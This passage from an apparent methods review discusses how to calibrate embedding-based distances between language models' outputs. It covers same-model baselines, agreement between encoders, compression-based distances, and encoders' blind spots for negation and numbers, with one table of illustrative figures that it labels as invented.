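Other studies found the same pattern. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that changing the encoder shifted all scores systematically but kept the ranking of the models. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) compares results only within each encoder because the scale of cosines depends on the encoder. But rankings can change when differences are small. In the keyword study, adding automatically recorded details to short comments by non-experts helped with one encoder and hurt with the other. Khan and colleagues treat such disagreements as a sign of uncertainty, which seems right.

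### Calibrating with repeated samples from one model

The natural baseline for distances between models is the distance between two batches of responses from the same model. The researcher collects repeated responses to the same queries, splits one model's responses at random into two batches, and computes the distance between them as for two different models. Repeating the split many times shows how much this distance varies. The batches must be as large as those in the real comparison, because distances between averages shrink as batches grow.

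The numbers below are invented. The reference pair is two models that the researcher already knows to be very different.

| | Encoder X | Encoder Y |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, average distance | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Same model, standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Models A and B | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Reference pair | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The raw distance between A and B is almost three times as large with encoder Y as with encoder X, but encoder X gives stronger evidence that they differ. The distance is three standard deviations above the same-model average with encoder X and only one with encoder Y.

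A rescaling like the one in the keyword study sets the same-model distance to 0 and the reference pair's distance to 1. With encoder X, the distance between A and B becomes (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10), or 0.2. With encoder Y, it becomes (0.45 − 0.40) / (0.65 − 0.40), which is also 0.2. The rescaled difference between the models is the same with both encoders, but detecting it takes more responses with encoder Y.

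A more exact correction is possible for squared distances between averages. Random variation increases the squared distance between models A and B by, on average, the mean of the squared same-model distances for A and for B. Subtracting that mean gives an unbiased estimate of the true squared distance.

A model that always gives its most probable answer gives the same answer each time it is run on a prompt, so the same-model distance is zero. The researcher can instead use the distance produced by a harmless change, such as an extra space in the system prompt, as the baseline and check whether the difference of interest is clearly larger.

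### What agreement between encoders can show

If two encoders still agree after calibration, the result is less likely to be an artifact of one of them. The strength of this evidence depends on the kind of difference being measured and on how similar the encoders are.

*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to map largely unprompted outputs from 16 models. A second map, made with Llama-embed-nemotron-8b, looked "strikingly similar". For example, the GPT-OSS models again concentrated on science and technology, and the Llama models on the liberal arts. But the maps were compared by eye, and the second used a different plotting setting to make the comparison easier. Computing the distances between all 120 pairs of models with each encoder, then correlating the two sets of distances, would have been a stronger test.

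Those models also differed in subject, which general encoders represent well. When the difference was a sentence about values in a system prompt, results were much less consistent across the four general encoders that Helm and colleagues compared. Stable results for differences in subject therefore do not show that results for subtler differences would be stable.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) made a more thorough check in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 448,500 responses from 23 open models in 13 languages and tested whether one model's repeated answers are more alike than answers by different people. They measured similarity with three encoders and also without an encoder, by the overlap between the sets of four-character strings in two texts.

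| Measure | Same model | Different people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.857 | 0.657 | 0.200 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.870 | 0.727 | 0.143 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.866 | 0.666 | 0.200 |
| Four-character strings | 0.275 | 0.133 | 0.141 |

The gap was positive in all 13 languages with every measure, so the main conclusion holds. The ranking of languages by gap size is less certain, although Basque always had the smallest gap. For the other twelve, the encoders largely agreed, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.85. Their correlation with the ranking from character strings was only 0.38 and not significant. If the team had used only encoders, it could have taken the ranking to be reliable. The string measure may not be right either, because four characters carry more meaning in Chinese than in English.

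Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found something that agreeing encoders missed. They compared the 703 pairs formed by 38 models, and three encoders ranked the pairs much alike, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. They also measured how well two responses compress together. If C is the compressed length, the distance between responses x and y is

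(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

For example, if two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together, the distance is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. To remove the influence of length and character frequencies, the team repeated the calculation with each response's bytes shuffled and kept only the part of the original distances that the shuffled distances did not predict.

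Pairs of models further apart on the compression measure gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, even after the team controlled for encoder distance and the models' accuracy. The association was modest, with an average partial correlation of −0.22. Encoder distance, which measures difference in meaning, predicted no such reduction once the compression measure was held constant. The results from the three encoders agreed, but they left out information useful for choosing models that will not all make the same mistake.

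### Shared blind spots

General encoders tend to miss the same things because their developers use similar losses and overlapping data. The 13 encoders that Deng and colleagues tested on numbers averaged barely better than chance, so two of them could easily both rate a 5 mg and a 50 mg recommendation as the same. Adding encoders from a related field does not always help. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested two general and two code-oriented encoders on solutions to mathematics problems, and none reliably captured differences in approach beyond the wording.

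Tests of whether encoders miss changes in meaning need to control for wording. *Sentence Smith* (2025) found that negations and antonyms often mislead encoders, but a negation usually changes one word, while a paraphrase may change nearly all of them. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) reports that reversing a text's meaning moved its vector less than restating it did in all 180 comparisons that didn't control for this difference. When the reversal and the restatement shared a similar number of words with the original, the reversal moved the vector more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The encoders do register negation, but wording affects their vectors more. Two models' answers normally differ in wording too, so this remains a problem for anyone who relies on raw distances.

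A second measure is useful when it differs in kind from the first, such as a comparison of character strings used alongside a sentence encoder. The two can disagree without either being faulty. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), a style encoder could not capture diversity of meaning, as expected from its training.

The test with edited answers described earlier is a more direct check. If no encoder can separate a model's original responses from copies with "5 mg" changed to "50 mg", the encoders' agreement that two real models give the same advice is not evidence that the models recommend the same doses.
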